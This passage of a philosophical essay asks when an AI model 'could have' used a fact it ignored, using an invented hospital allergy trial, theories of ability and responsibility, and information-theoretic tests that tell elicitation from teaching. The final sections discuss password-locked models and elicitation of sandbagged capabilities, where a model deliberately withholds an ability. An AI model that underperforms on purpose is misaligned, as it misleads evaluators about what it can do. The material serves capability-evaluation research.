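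Austin makes a related distinction while discussing an example from the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith. A man read *Persuasion* last night. He could have read *Emma* instead, but he couldn't have read *Werther*, because he doesn't know German. If there was no copy of *Emma* in the house, he had the ability to read it but not the opportunity. Austin suggests that "can" sometimes refers only to ability, sometimes only to opportunity, and sometimes, in an "all-in" sense, to both.

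The hospital's three possible failures fit this scheme. A model that never received the note was like a man with no copy of *Emma*. A model that received the note but couldn't interpret it was like a man with a German book who couldn't read German. A model that could have used the note but didn't was like the man who had *Emma* on the shelf and read *Persuasion* instead.

Vihvelin also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities, so copies of the same model running at two hospitals do too. If only one hospital's software passes the notes to the model, only that hospital's copy has the wide ability to use them.

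Boylan and Schultheis point out in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" usually implies that he lifted it. They argue that, on this reading, the sentence also presupposes that he tried. For a report on a model, "could have used the note" is therefore safer than "was able to use the note", which could leave readers thinking that the model did use it.

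### Doing one thing by trying another

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what the agent tries to do. In their "act conditional analysis", S can do A if and only if there is some action B, practically available to S, such that S would do A if S tried to do B:

Can(S, A) ⟺ ∃B ∈ Available(S): S does A in the closest world where S tries to do B

B can be the same action as A, but it doesn't have to be. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and fail, but if he tried to work on a paper instead, he would breathe normally. The analysis also handles some missed golf shots. If a gust of wind blew the ball off course, but the golfer would have reached the green by aiming to the right of a certain tree, then he could have made the shot.

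An action is usually "practically available" if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing or avoiding some act A, which normally requires knowing that it would have that result. Suppose Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons, and only button seven wins a prize. She can press button seven, but she doesn't know it's the winner, so it sounds wrong to say that she can win the prize. If the buttons were in the cockpit of a falling plane and the crew asked who could turn on the autopilot, Lizzie would be wrong to answer "I can!" Yet a bystander who knows which button works can truthfully say that she can win and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective one, which depends on all the facts.

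Their analysis resembles the variant test in requiring that at least one of a limited set of alternatives succeeds. Their set is limited by practical availability, while the variant test's is limited by distance. The variant test is closer to the objective reading, because a short prompt that works counts even if nobody at the hospital would have thought of it.

Kittle raises three objections. The first concerns Larry, for whom Mandelkern and colleagues say that taking a red candy isn't practically available, since it wouldn't be a reasonable choice for someone with his phobia. But Larry might not know he has the phobia. He could then deliberate, reasonably decide to take a red candy and find himself unable to try. Kittle argues that if practical availability doesn't capture what Larry is able to try, the counterexamples remain. If it does, then it is already an account of what he can do,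 because trying is acting, and the conditional adds nothing. Mandelkern and colleagues had said that they wanted to clarify ability claims, not reduce them to something simpler. That is a fair aim for a theory of language, but someone testing an AI system needs a criterion that doesn't already assume what the system could have done.

Kittle's second objection is to their account of general abilities, which depend on what happens in enough "normal" situations. Mary can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorize a pack, but no single set of normal conditions suits them both. Kittle thinks that what the speaker has in mind determines which conditions matter. Similarly, one model might use allergy notes only when they come last in the prompt, and another only when they come first. A benchmark with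 one standard layout would make one of them look unable to use the notes at all.

The last objection is that many things have powers but can't try to do anything. An asteroid can cause a mass extinction, and a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an elevator can carry 3,000 pounds because its operator could load it and press "up", so the thing with the ability need not be the one that tries. Kittle replies that an asteroid has no operator. Mandelkern and colleagues' answer works better for a language model, since somebody has to type the prompt. The variant test also works whether or not models try to do anything.

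### Considering a fact that hasn't come to mind

Using information raises a difficulty that putting and swimming don't. Suppose a physician read the penicillin note two years ago and doesn't think of it as she writes the prescription. On the simple conditional analysis, she could have considered the patient's reaction if she would have considered it had she tried. But to try to consider that particular reaction, she must already have it in mind, and then she is considering it, so the conditional is true. It is also true of a physician who has lost all memory of the note, because supposing that she tries means supposing that she has the reaction in mind. The analysis therefore implies that anybody could have considered anything.

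The act conditional analysis helps because the physician can try something more general than considering the reaction, such as going through a checklist of allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If doing so would have brought the note to mind, then on this analysis she could have considered the reaction. The checklist wouldn't have helped the physician who has lost the memory, so the analysis correctly distinguishes the two.

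The checklist works because doctors know in advance that allergies matter. In Christiano's plagiarism example, the writer has no such list. It can ask whether the plot resembles anything it has read, but nothing may come to mind. Going through a million stories one by one would work only if it could recall each one. Like Lizzie, it may have the right option available without knowing which one it is.

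Replacing "if it tried" with "if it were slightly different" avoids the difficulty, because the system doesn't have to aim at the missing fact and nobody has to mention it. A small change to a model's parameters might make it compare notes with prescriptions more often, and the penicillin reaction would then come up for the patients who had one. But the no-supply condition rules out the prompt "consider this patient's penicillin reaction", which repeats the mistake of the simple analysis.

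However, the replacement doesn't answer Lehrer's objection. A physician with a slightly better memory would have remembered the note, but the actual physician had to rely on the memory she had. The no-supply condition excludes changes that give her the fact, but it may still allow changes that give her the ability to recall it.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of model abilities

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis of ability to machine-learning models. They begin with three requirements for any account of a model's abilities and illustrate them with a man called Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries.

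The first is reliability. Kevin might get one vase right by luck. A program that picked every word at random would also occasionally produce any given correct answer, but it would have almost no abilities.

An account also has to separate competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when the room is dark or he is distracted. A model's answers similarly depend on what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions, such as the prompt's wording and the method for choosing among likely next words. Better conditions can improve the answers without giving the model a new ability.

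The remaining requirement is non-coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorized the labels, or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in the worst condition. Similarly, BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed to make the shortcuts fail.

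Philosophers disagree about whether an accidental success shows ability. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. Once he has hit it, it is hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. *Ability and Possibility* criticizes a rival theory, on which people can do whatever the relevant facts allow, and attributes many of its problems to its accepting accidental success as proof of ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that a fluke shows only what the circumstances allowed. That seems right for general abilities, since this player cannot hit the bullseye reliably.

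Their definition adds a condition about what the model is doing:

M can do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds in doing A when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing A.

They call the condition after "if" trying, but they don't assume that the model has intentions. Under the behavioral test they propose for trying, an output is directed at A if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to A and stays the same when the input changes in other ways.

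Suppose someone asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. If it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57." The model still gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. If the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may produce 57 by chance, but rewording the question could easily change the answer. If a model's answers respond to the numbers in the right way but are often wrong, it is trying to add but doing it badly.

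To apply the definition, a tester asks many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that fail the behavioral test. If the model succeeds reliably on the remaining questions under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

In the invented allergy trial, the bee-sting copies already make a change that matters. The tester would add copies that reword the note without changing its meaning. The original model's prescriptions hardly respond to the notes, so it isn't trying to follow them, and its bad prescriptions don't count against its ability. With the added sentence in the prompt, most of its prescriptions do respond, and nearly all of those are presumably safe. So the definition and the variant test both support the conclusion that the model could have used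 such notes.

The choice of A matters, however, because some choices make the conditional true almost automatically. If A is "using the note", a model that tries to do A has a prescription that changes with the note, which is almost what using the note means. "Avoiding drugs that the notes rule out" is a better choice, because a model can try to do this and fail. For example, it could read the note and switch from amoxicillin-clavulanate to ampicillin, which is also a penicillin.

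Another problem is that Harding and Sharadin allow any rule for turning a question into a prompt. Such a rule could include doing the addition and writing "the answer is 57" under the question. If the tester changed 23 to 24, the prompt would then contain 58, and a model that only copied the number would pass the behavioral test. The tester can expose the copying by putting a wrong number in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin recommend checks of this kind, but the tester has to think of the alternative explanation first, whereas the no-supply condition excludes such a prompt from the start.

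They also admit that no behavioral test can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, as might be true of understanding a language and tracking which words occur together. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester may have no irrelevant change to try. It is also unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorized answer. Because behavior always fits several explanations, they expect some cases to require interventions on the model's internal states. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a definition based only on the model's internals, which counts a model as able to add if any circuit in it can add, even if that circuit is never active.

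Harding and Sharadin also use their account to explain what fine-tuning does. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its answers, partly to stop it from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually changes how often the model tries but leaves the underlying ability in place, because the right prompt or a little more fine-tuning can bring the behavior back. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, we would want to say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's candy example raises the same problem. They suggest adopting the solution from Mandelkern and colleagues, and counting an action as available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

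They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, because they think fine-tuning differs from training only in degree. If the fine-tuned model succeeds after very little computing compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They add that the amount of computing required might measure how hard the ability is to bring out. In the allergy trial, the prompted version would therefore provide direct evidence about the original model, since only the background conditions changed. The version fine-tuned on other drugs would provide only indirect evidence.

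## Whether a different version shows what this one could do

If a fine-tuned model is a different model from the original, as Harding and Sharadin believe, its success may seem to prove nothing about the original. The same objection applies to any variant. It has three premises:

1. The variant differs from the original in its prompt, settings or parameters, so it is a different system.
2. When the variant uses the information, that is a fact about the variant.
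3. A fact about one system doesn't show what a different system could do.

If all three are true, no variant can show what the original could have done.

The first premise is weak when only the prompt changes, because the same parameters process the note as before. But even if we accept it, the third premise is too strong. Engineers load one bolt until it breaks to learn how much the others in the batch can hold, and the test is informative because all the bolts came from the same steel and the same machine. Similarly, a tester who relies on a variant needs a reason to think that whatever made the variant succeed was already present in the original. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about whether what a person would have done in other circumstances matters to their responsibility for what they did.

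### The intervener who never acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, which many philosophers had denied. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not get involved. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a facial twitch that always precedes one choice and never the other. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to do it, by a threat, a potion or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

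Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's presence made the action inevitable but did nothing to bring it about. If we remove Black from the story, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that an inability excuses people only when they acted as they did *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise.

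One objection to Frankfurt's argument is the "flicker of freedom" reply, described in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. It holds that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers that an involuntary twitch is too slight to be what makes someone responsible. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism but rejects his argument, on the grounds that stories like this one shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts out believing the principle.

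Whoever is right about responsibility, the example separates what would have happened in other circumstances from how the actual result came about. Suppose the hospital's software would replace any other antibiotic with amoxicillin-clavulanate, but the model recommends that drug itself, so the software never intervenes. The patient would have received the drug whatever the model recommended, but this doesn't explain why the model ignored the note. To find out, the tester has to examine the process that produced the recommendation. Similarly, if a variant succeeds through a process that played no part in the original, as the version with the note-reading module did, its success reveals little about the original.

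### Holding the mechanism fixed

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility around this distinction in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They ask about the "mechanism" that actually produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation. In Frankfurt's example, we keep Jones's deliberation as it was, leave Black out, and ask how that deliberation would have responded to other reasons. Someone has "guidance control" of an action if the action comes from their own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons.

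Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two parts of this responsiveness:

- Receptivity is the capacity to recognize reasons. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognizes it. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
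- Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognized reasons into choices and actions. A mechanism is weakly reactive if there is at least one such situation in which the agent recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, you are receptive to at least one reason. But if you wouldn't have recognized a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason, your pattern of recognition makes no sense, and under the theory you aren't responsible for buying the ticket.

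Basu and colleagues tested a hospital model whose internal states held information about hazards that its answers missed. The model had something like receptivity without enough reactivity. The parallel is loose because a model can hold information about a hazard without recognizing it as a reason.

The theory also suggests an answer to the objection that a variant is a different system. Fischer says other possible worlds matter in his account only because they help specify dispositions of the actual sequence of events. Similarly, a variant can matter as evidence of a disposition the original already had.

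This answer works better for some variants than for others. Fischer and Ravizza change the reasons while keeping the mechanism fixed, but the variant test changes the system itself and leaves the facts of the case as they were. If the change is an added sentence in the prompt, the parameters stay the same, so we can reasonably say the same mechanism is operating. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and the tester then has to show that the part responsible for the variant's response was there before. The theory gives little help with this, because it is unclear when two processes count as the same kind of mechanism. The philosopher Michael McKenna has sketched a standard based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions, but that can't settle whether two sets of parameters contain the same mechanism.

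### The agoraphobe and the fire

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of receptivity but only one instance of reactivity, because they believe reactivity is "all of a piece". In their view, a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason.

The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this with the case of Fred, which *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) quotes at length. Fred is so agoraphobic that he hasn't left his house in ten years, whatever his family has offered him, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire. If his house had been burning, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Fred's mechanism thus reacts to at least one sufficient reason, so the theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts that he is, since Fred didn't choose his phobia and only something as frightening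 as a fire would get him out.

Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, so they call him responsible to distinguish him from someone whose brain another person is controlling. But in their sense, being responsible only makes someone a candidate for blame or praise, and they wouldn't blame Fred. They also still hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason, so in their view Fred's mechanism could have reacted even to the wedding.

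The distinction between responsibility and blame makes their verdict on Fred easier to accept, but it doesn't support the claim about the wedding. A fire might get Fred out of the house because he fears it more than he fears leaving, but that wouldn't show that his wish to see his daughter marry could do the same. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses evidence from psychopathy to argue against the claim, on the grounds that reactivity divides into at least two subsystems.

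Fischer later said he could accept a stronger condition that excludes Fred. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which reacting only in the outer spheres might not be enough for responsibility. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, keep the low threshold but measure how far above it someone is. Marcia is depressed, has trouble getting off the couch, and breaks her promise to collect you from the airport. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a movie he has already seen many times. Both would have gone out for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both are responsible. Coates and Swenson measure reactivity by how similar to ours the nearest world is in which the person acts on a sufficient reason. They think Thomas is more reactive and therefore more to blame, since he would presumably have gone to the airport if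 the movie had been slightly duller.

A tester can do something similar by reporting the smallest change that worked. Suppose a note about a swollen throat doesn't change a model's prescription, but a note saying "Nearly died after penicillin, never give it again" does. The second note is like Fred's fire. It shows that the model's prescriptions can depend on the notes, but not that the model could have used the first note.

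### Using one fact and using another

Receptivity can have gaps too. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognize that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognize that yours is. His receptivity has only one gap, and he acts on the reasons he recognizes, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognize. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that such an odd gap makes his whole pattern unintelligible, then Tony isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows her pain matters.

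Todd and Tognazzini add a further condition, receptivity to the actual reason, which requires a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognizes it. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer likewise says that the mechanism must be "keyed to" the incentive that the agent ignored. Todd and Tognazzini prefer their condition to the claim that anyone who can recognize one reason of a given type can recognize them all. That claim has some appeal, because if a friend sees why he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect him of being obstinate. But they point out that Tony might be blind to pain as a whole and still recognize every other type of reason.

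In the variant test, F therefore has to be the fact in dispute. A variant that uses a codeine reaction doesn't show that the original could have used a penicillin reaction, and even success with most penicillin notes leaves some doubt about a particular one. In the RxEval follow-up, repeating the allergy list stopped the models from choosing a listed drug in most cases but not all. The assumption about types is also riskier for a model than for a friend who breaks promises, because we have long experience of which reasons go together for people. A model might treat "throat swelled" and "trouble breathing" quite differently, so a tester who wants to generalize should try both.

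If the tester keeps the same fact in place, a model with the same parameters, prompt and seed will fail to use the note again, so something else has to vary, such as the order of the record or the seed. The tester then learns whether this mechanism can take this fact into account in slightly different circumstances, which is about as close as anyone can get to Todd and Tognazzini's condition.

### Facts that nobody noticed

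Jones performs an action, but a model that ignores a note fails to do something, and inability may matter more for omissions. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses John, who sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to attempt a rescue. The child was going to drown one second later, so John couldn't have saved it, though he didn't know that. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but apparently not for failing to save the child. So even if Frankfurt is right about actions, we still have reason to ask whether someone who overlooked a fact could have considered it.

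Negligence cases regularly raise this question. In *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Greenberg describes a doctor who prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it. She wasn't aware of any risk, so some legal theorists thought that punishing people like her would be punishment without fault. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed. He held that what matters is whether people had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. These capacities include being able to stop and think, to remember, and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone who has them could have thought about the risk even though it didn't occur to them.

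Hart also described evidence that someone could *not* have helped it, such as a history of defective memory, or repeated instructions and punishments that made no difference. A tester who tries many prompts and rounds of training without success collects similar evidence. Hart's test also doesn't specify what to hold fixed. Greenberg asks whether we should hold fixed only the person's circumstances, or also their age and experience, or even the fact that they were distracted or drunk. Anyone deciding which variants are nearby faces a similar choice.

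### Can ignorance be blameworthy?

Rosen (2004), in *Skepticism about moral responsibility*, argued that we can rarely be confident that anybody deserves blame. The physician who forgot the penicillin note illustrates the argument. If her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it, we have to look for something she did earlier. Perhaps she failed to copy the reaction into the allergy field two years ago. But if that didn't occur to her either, the same question arises about her earlier ignorance. As *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) explains, Rosen thinks that blame can begin only with an akratic act, one that a person commits in full knowledge that it is wrong. The physician would have had to leave the field empty knowing that she shouldn't. Rosen argues that we seldom have good enough grounds to believe that such an act occurred.

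In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick denies that there has to be such a moment. People can be to blame for their ignorance because of vices they exercised voluntarily when they should have been informing themselves. For example, a physician who is too arrogant to read the nurses' notes may never think she is doing anything wrong.

The philosopher George Sher goes further and defends what he calls "responsibility without awareness". He thinks people can be to blame for wrongs they commit in ignorance if they are ignorant because they failed to meet a standard that applies to them. Which standards apply to them depends on their cognitive abilities. Randolph Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, gives an everyday example of a similar view. His wife asks him to buy milk on the way home, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the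 store and arrives without the milk. He did nothing wrong earlier, because it was reasonable to trust his memory for such a short time, but Clarke thinks he is still slightly to blame.

One objection is that Clarke couldn't have bought the milk because he wasn't thinking about it. He replies that this confuses being unable to buy the milk while unaware of his plan with being unable to buy it at all. Perhaps he couldn't have bought it while unaware of his plan, but he could have recalled the plan, for instance by asking himself whether he was forgetting something, and then bought the milk. The same confusion can arise with a model. The original model couldn't have used the note while its processing stayed exactly as it was, but it may have been able to process the note differently.

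Clarke holds that a morally responsible person is to blame if they were free in failing to do what they ought to have done and their unawareness fell below a cognitive standard that applied to them, given their abilities and situation. His own lapse was substandard because he almost always remembers such plans and nothing extraordinary distracted him.

### "Could have considered" and "should have considered"

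Clarke uses an example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman to show how the standard works. Sam walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer, the millionth, will win a prize. He could have gone in and won, but he had no reason to suspect this, so his wife can't fairly blame him. Suppose instead that Sam had read in that morning's paper that a mannequin in the window would raise its hand when the next customer was due to win. He walks past the raised hand without making the connection. Sam could have gone in in both versions, but it makes sense to say that he *should* have realized the next customer would win only in the second.

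Greenberg thinks that people may not be to blame for a failure even if they had the capacity and opportunity to avoid it. In a case from Sher, a mother leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, as she has often done without harm. A dispute at the school takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it loses consciousness. Sher considers her blameworthy, but Greenberg thinks that a reasonable and conscientious person might have made the same mistake. In a real case Greenberg discusses, *State v Williams* (1971), two Native American parents thought that their infant had a toothache and didn't take him to a doctor, partly because they feared that the authorities would take him away. The tooth was infected, and he died. A court convicted them of manslaughter. They had recognized illness in their son before, so they probably could have recognized it this time, but Greenberg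 doubts that they deserved punishment. Following the legal theorist Andrew Simester, Greenberg treats capacity as a precondition of blame and adds that the failure must also show ill will or too little good will.

The variant test can show at most that a system could have considered a fact. Whether it should have done so depends on a separate standard. Clarke can point to his own good record of remembering, but the original model in the allergy trial hardly ever used the notes, so missing one more wasn't a lapse from its usual performance. If it should have used the note, that is because hospitals require prescribers to check for allergies. A model also doesn't have to use every fact it could, such as the patient's favorite color.

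Christiano's overseer needs both judgments before giving an action a low score for ignoring a fact. The overseer doesn't have to decide whether the model showed ill will, because a low score is meant to change what the model does next.

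## Telling elicitation from teaching

In the invented allergy trial, the version fine-tuned on records about other drugs avoided penicillins for 88% of the patients with a penicillin reaction, compared with 20% for the original. The training may have brought out an ability to check notes against prescriptions that the original already had, which researchers call elicitation, or it may have taught the model that ability. The result is evidence of what the original could have done only if the training elicited the ability, but the scores look the same in both cases.

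The same problem is easier to spot in prompts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses the example of translating single words from French. A prompt can fairly bring out a model's French by asking it to imitate a professional translator, but not by including a French-English dictionary. A tester can find the dictionary by reading the prompt. Fine-tuning might put the same information somewhere among billions of slightly altered parameters, where nobody can read it, so testers need indirect safeguards.

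### Safeguards against supplied information

One safeguard is to train on some facts and test on others that the first set doesn't reveal. The allergy trial did this by training on aspirin, codeine and sulfa drugs and testing on penicillins. Separating the facts is easy to get wrong because they can share a pattern. Most penicillins have generic names ending in "-cillin", so a single training record about ampicillin could teach the model a rule that also covers amoxicillin. Even if the facts are independent, the test doesn't show whether the training taught the model the habit of comparing notes with prescriptions.

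A comparison model can help tell elicitation from teaching. The tester gives the same training to a model known to lack the ability and sees how much it improves. If the original model's score rises from 20% to 88% and the comparison model's rises from 20% to 35%, teaching plausibly accounts for about 15 points of the original's 68-point gain. This assumes that the two models learn equally well. A much weaker model might learn nothing from records that would have taught the original a great deal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the training taught nothing. The ideal comparison is a copy of the original that lacks only the information being tested, but researchers can usually arrange that only for facts they have made up.

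Testers can also vary the amount of training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses a toy problem about collecting coupons to show what to look for. Suppose a task needs 20 unrelated facts and each training example shows one of them at random. A learner needs about 72 examples on average (20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20)) to see every fact at least once, and it can't do the whole task until then. A model that already has the 20 facts may need only one example, to show it which task to do. Teaching should therefore go through a phase in which each new example helps more than the last, while elicitation should bring most of its gains at the start. Some quick early gains are neither, since the model may just be learning to begin its replies with "The answer is", so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself.

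*Bits That Count* compared elicitation with teaching on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information to reach similar performance, and in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to bring out much of what the model could do.

### Comparing the size of the change with the size of the fact

If a variant shows much more information than its training could have supplied, most of that information must have been there before training. *Excess Description Length* makes this precise with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice fine-tunes hers on n examples. Bob has the questions but not the answers, and Alice wants him to end up with the same trained model. She sends him the answers one at a time. Bob's copy predicts each answer before it arrives, so an answer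 takes few bits to send if the model already gave it a high probability. After each answer, both update their copies in the same way.

The excess description length, EDL, is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the surprise, −log₂ p, of the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters just before training on that example. The sum is the length of Alice's whole message. θ* are the final parameters, and L_test is the final model's average surprise on new examples. Subtracting the second term leaves the information that the model absorbed from the training answers and can apply to new cases. If the training answers are random, the difference is zero on average, however long the training lasts.

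Now suppose that each of 50 training records pairs a patient's past reaction with a drug's brand name, and the model has to predict whether the drug is safe, which it is in half of the records. For the first ten records, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, so each answer takes one bit to encode. By then it has picked up the task, and for the other 40 it gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, so each takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits.

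Alice's message: 10 × 1 + 40 × 0.15 = 16 bits

EDL: 16 − 50 × 0.15 = 8.5 bits

The tester then asks the same kind of question about 300 other brand-name drugs, and the model gets 90% of them right. To answer 300 independent yes-or-no questions this well, a model needs at least

300 × (1 − 0.47) ≈ 159 bits

where 0.47 bits is the uncertainty that remains about an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong. Bob could rebuild the trained model from the original, the questions and a 16-bit message. So at least 143 of the 159 bits were in the original model or in the text of the questions.

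The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 300 answers are independent of one another. Generic names would break this assumption, because a rule about "-cillin" takes only a few bits and settles many drugs at once. That is why the example uses brand names.
- The text of the training records says nothing about the 300 drugs. Bob had this text from the start, so the 16 bits don't include it.
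- The tester didn't use the test answers to choose among training runs. Picking the best of 36 runs, for instance, can add up to log₂ 36, or about 5 bits.
- Luck played no large part, since the limit holds only on average.

The argument works for large bodies of knowledge but not for single facts. Telling a model whether Augmentin, a brand of amoxicillin-clavulanate, is a penicillin takes at most one bit if both answers seem equally likely, so a 16-bit message can easily convey it. To rule out teaching in that case, the tester has to keep the fact out of the training data.

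A few well-chosen bits of information can also improve a model's answers substantially. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. Ten bits or fewer closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. We wouldn't say that the small model could have got those answers by itself, even though the help would fit in two bytes.

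Limiting how many parameters training may change also limits how much it can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with estimates of up to 3.6. At 3.6 bits each, 100 parameters would hold 360 bits, but storing 1,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely answers, takes 2,000. These estimates are averages over whole models, so a single parameter might hold more, but 100 parameters stored in 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits.

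### Relearning after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model, for example about biological weapons, through further training known as unlearning. Afterward, the model answers questions on the topic badly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) investigated whether the knowledge was gone or just harder to reach. They defined removal strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and if unlearning has really removed this fact, the model's parameters should look the same as they would if the right answer had been 1949.

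Their experiment used the first safeguard. They took facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and tried three methods of making Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628), tested it on the remaining 157, and divided its score by the original model's score after the same retraining. When the unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact, this ratio was at least 88% with all three methods for facts from the model's original training, which means that most of the "unlearned" knowledge was still there.

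The ratio is slightly inflated because the questions were multiple-choice, and guessing among four answers scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a ratio of 88% means a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original's score. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from six learning rates and six stopping points. Selecting the best result could have supplied about 5 bits of information about the answers, but 157 four-way answers contain 314 bits, so the selection hardly matters.

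They also needed a comparison model that had never seen any of the birthdays, so they made up people with random birth years. This model reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so learning some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others. Such a control is much harder to arrange for real history, since any comparable model has been trained on text about the twentieth century.

The results for the birthdays were less clear. Deeb and Roger taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, then applied the three unlearning methods. Retraining recovered most of the birthdays after one method, but after the other two the ratio was below 35%, not much better than guessing. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are relatively superficial and therefore easier to remove. They recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from the original training, because tests on recently added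 facts can make a method look better than it is.

Retraining on other facts can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of its network, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this problem with a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others'. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the other hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The method doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

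### Models that withhold a known ability

With most models, nobody knows in advance whether the ability is there. The password-locked models of 2024 were an exception, because entering the password showed how well each one could perform.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of that performance without the password. A model can't learn to code from one program, so it must already have had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

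*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both work, but adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal states failed. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

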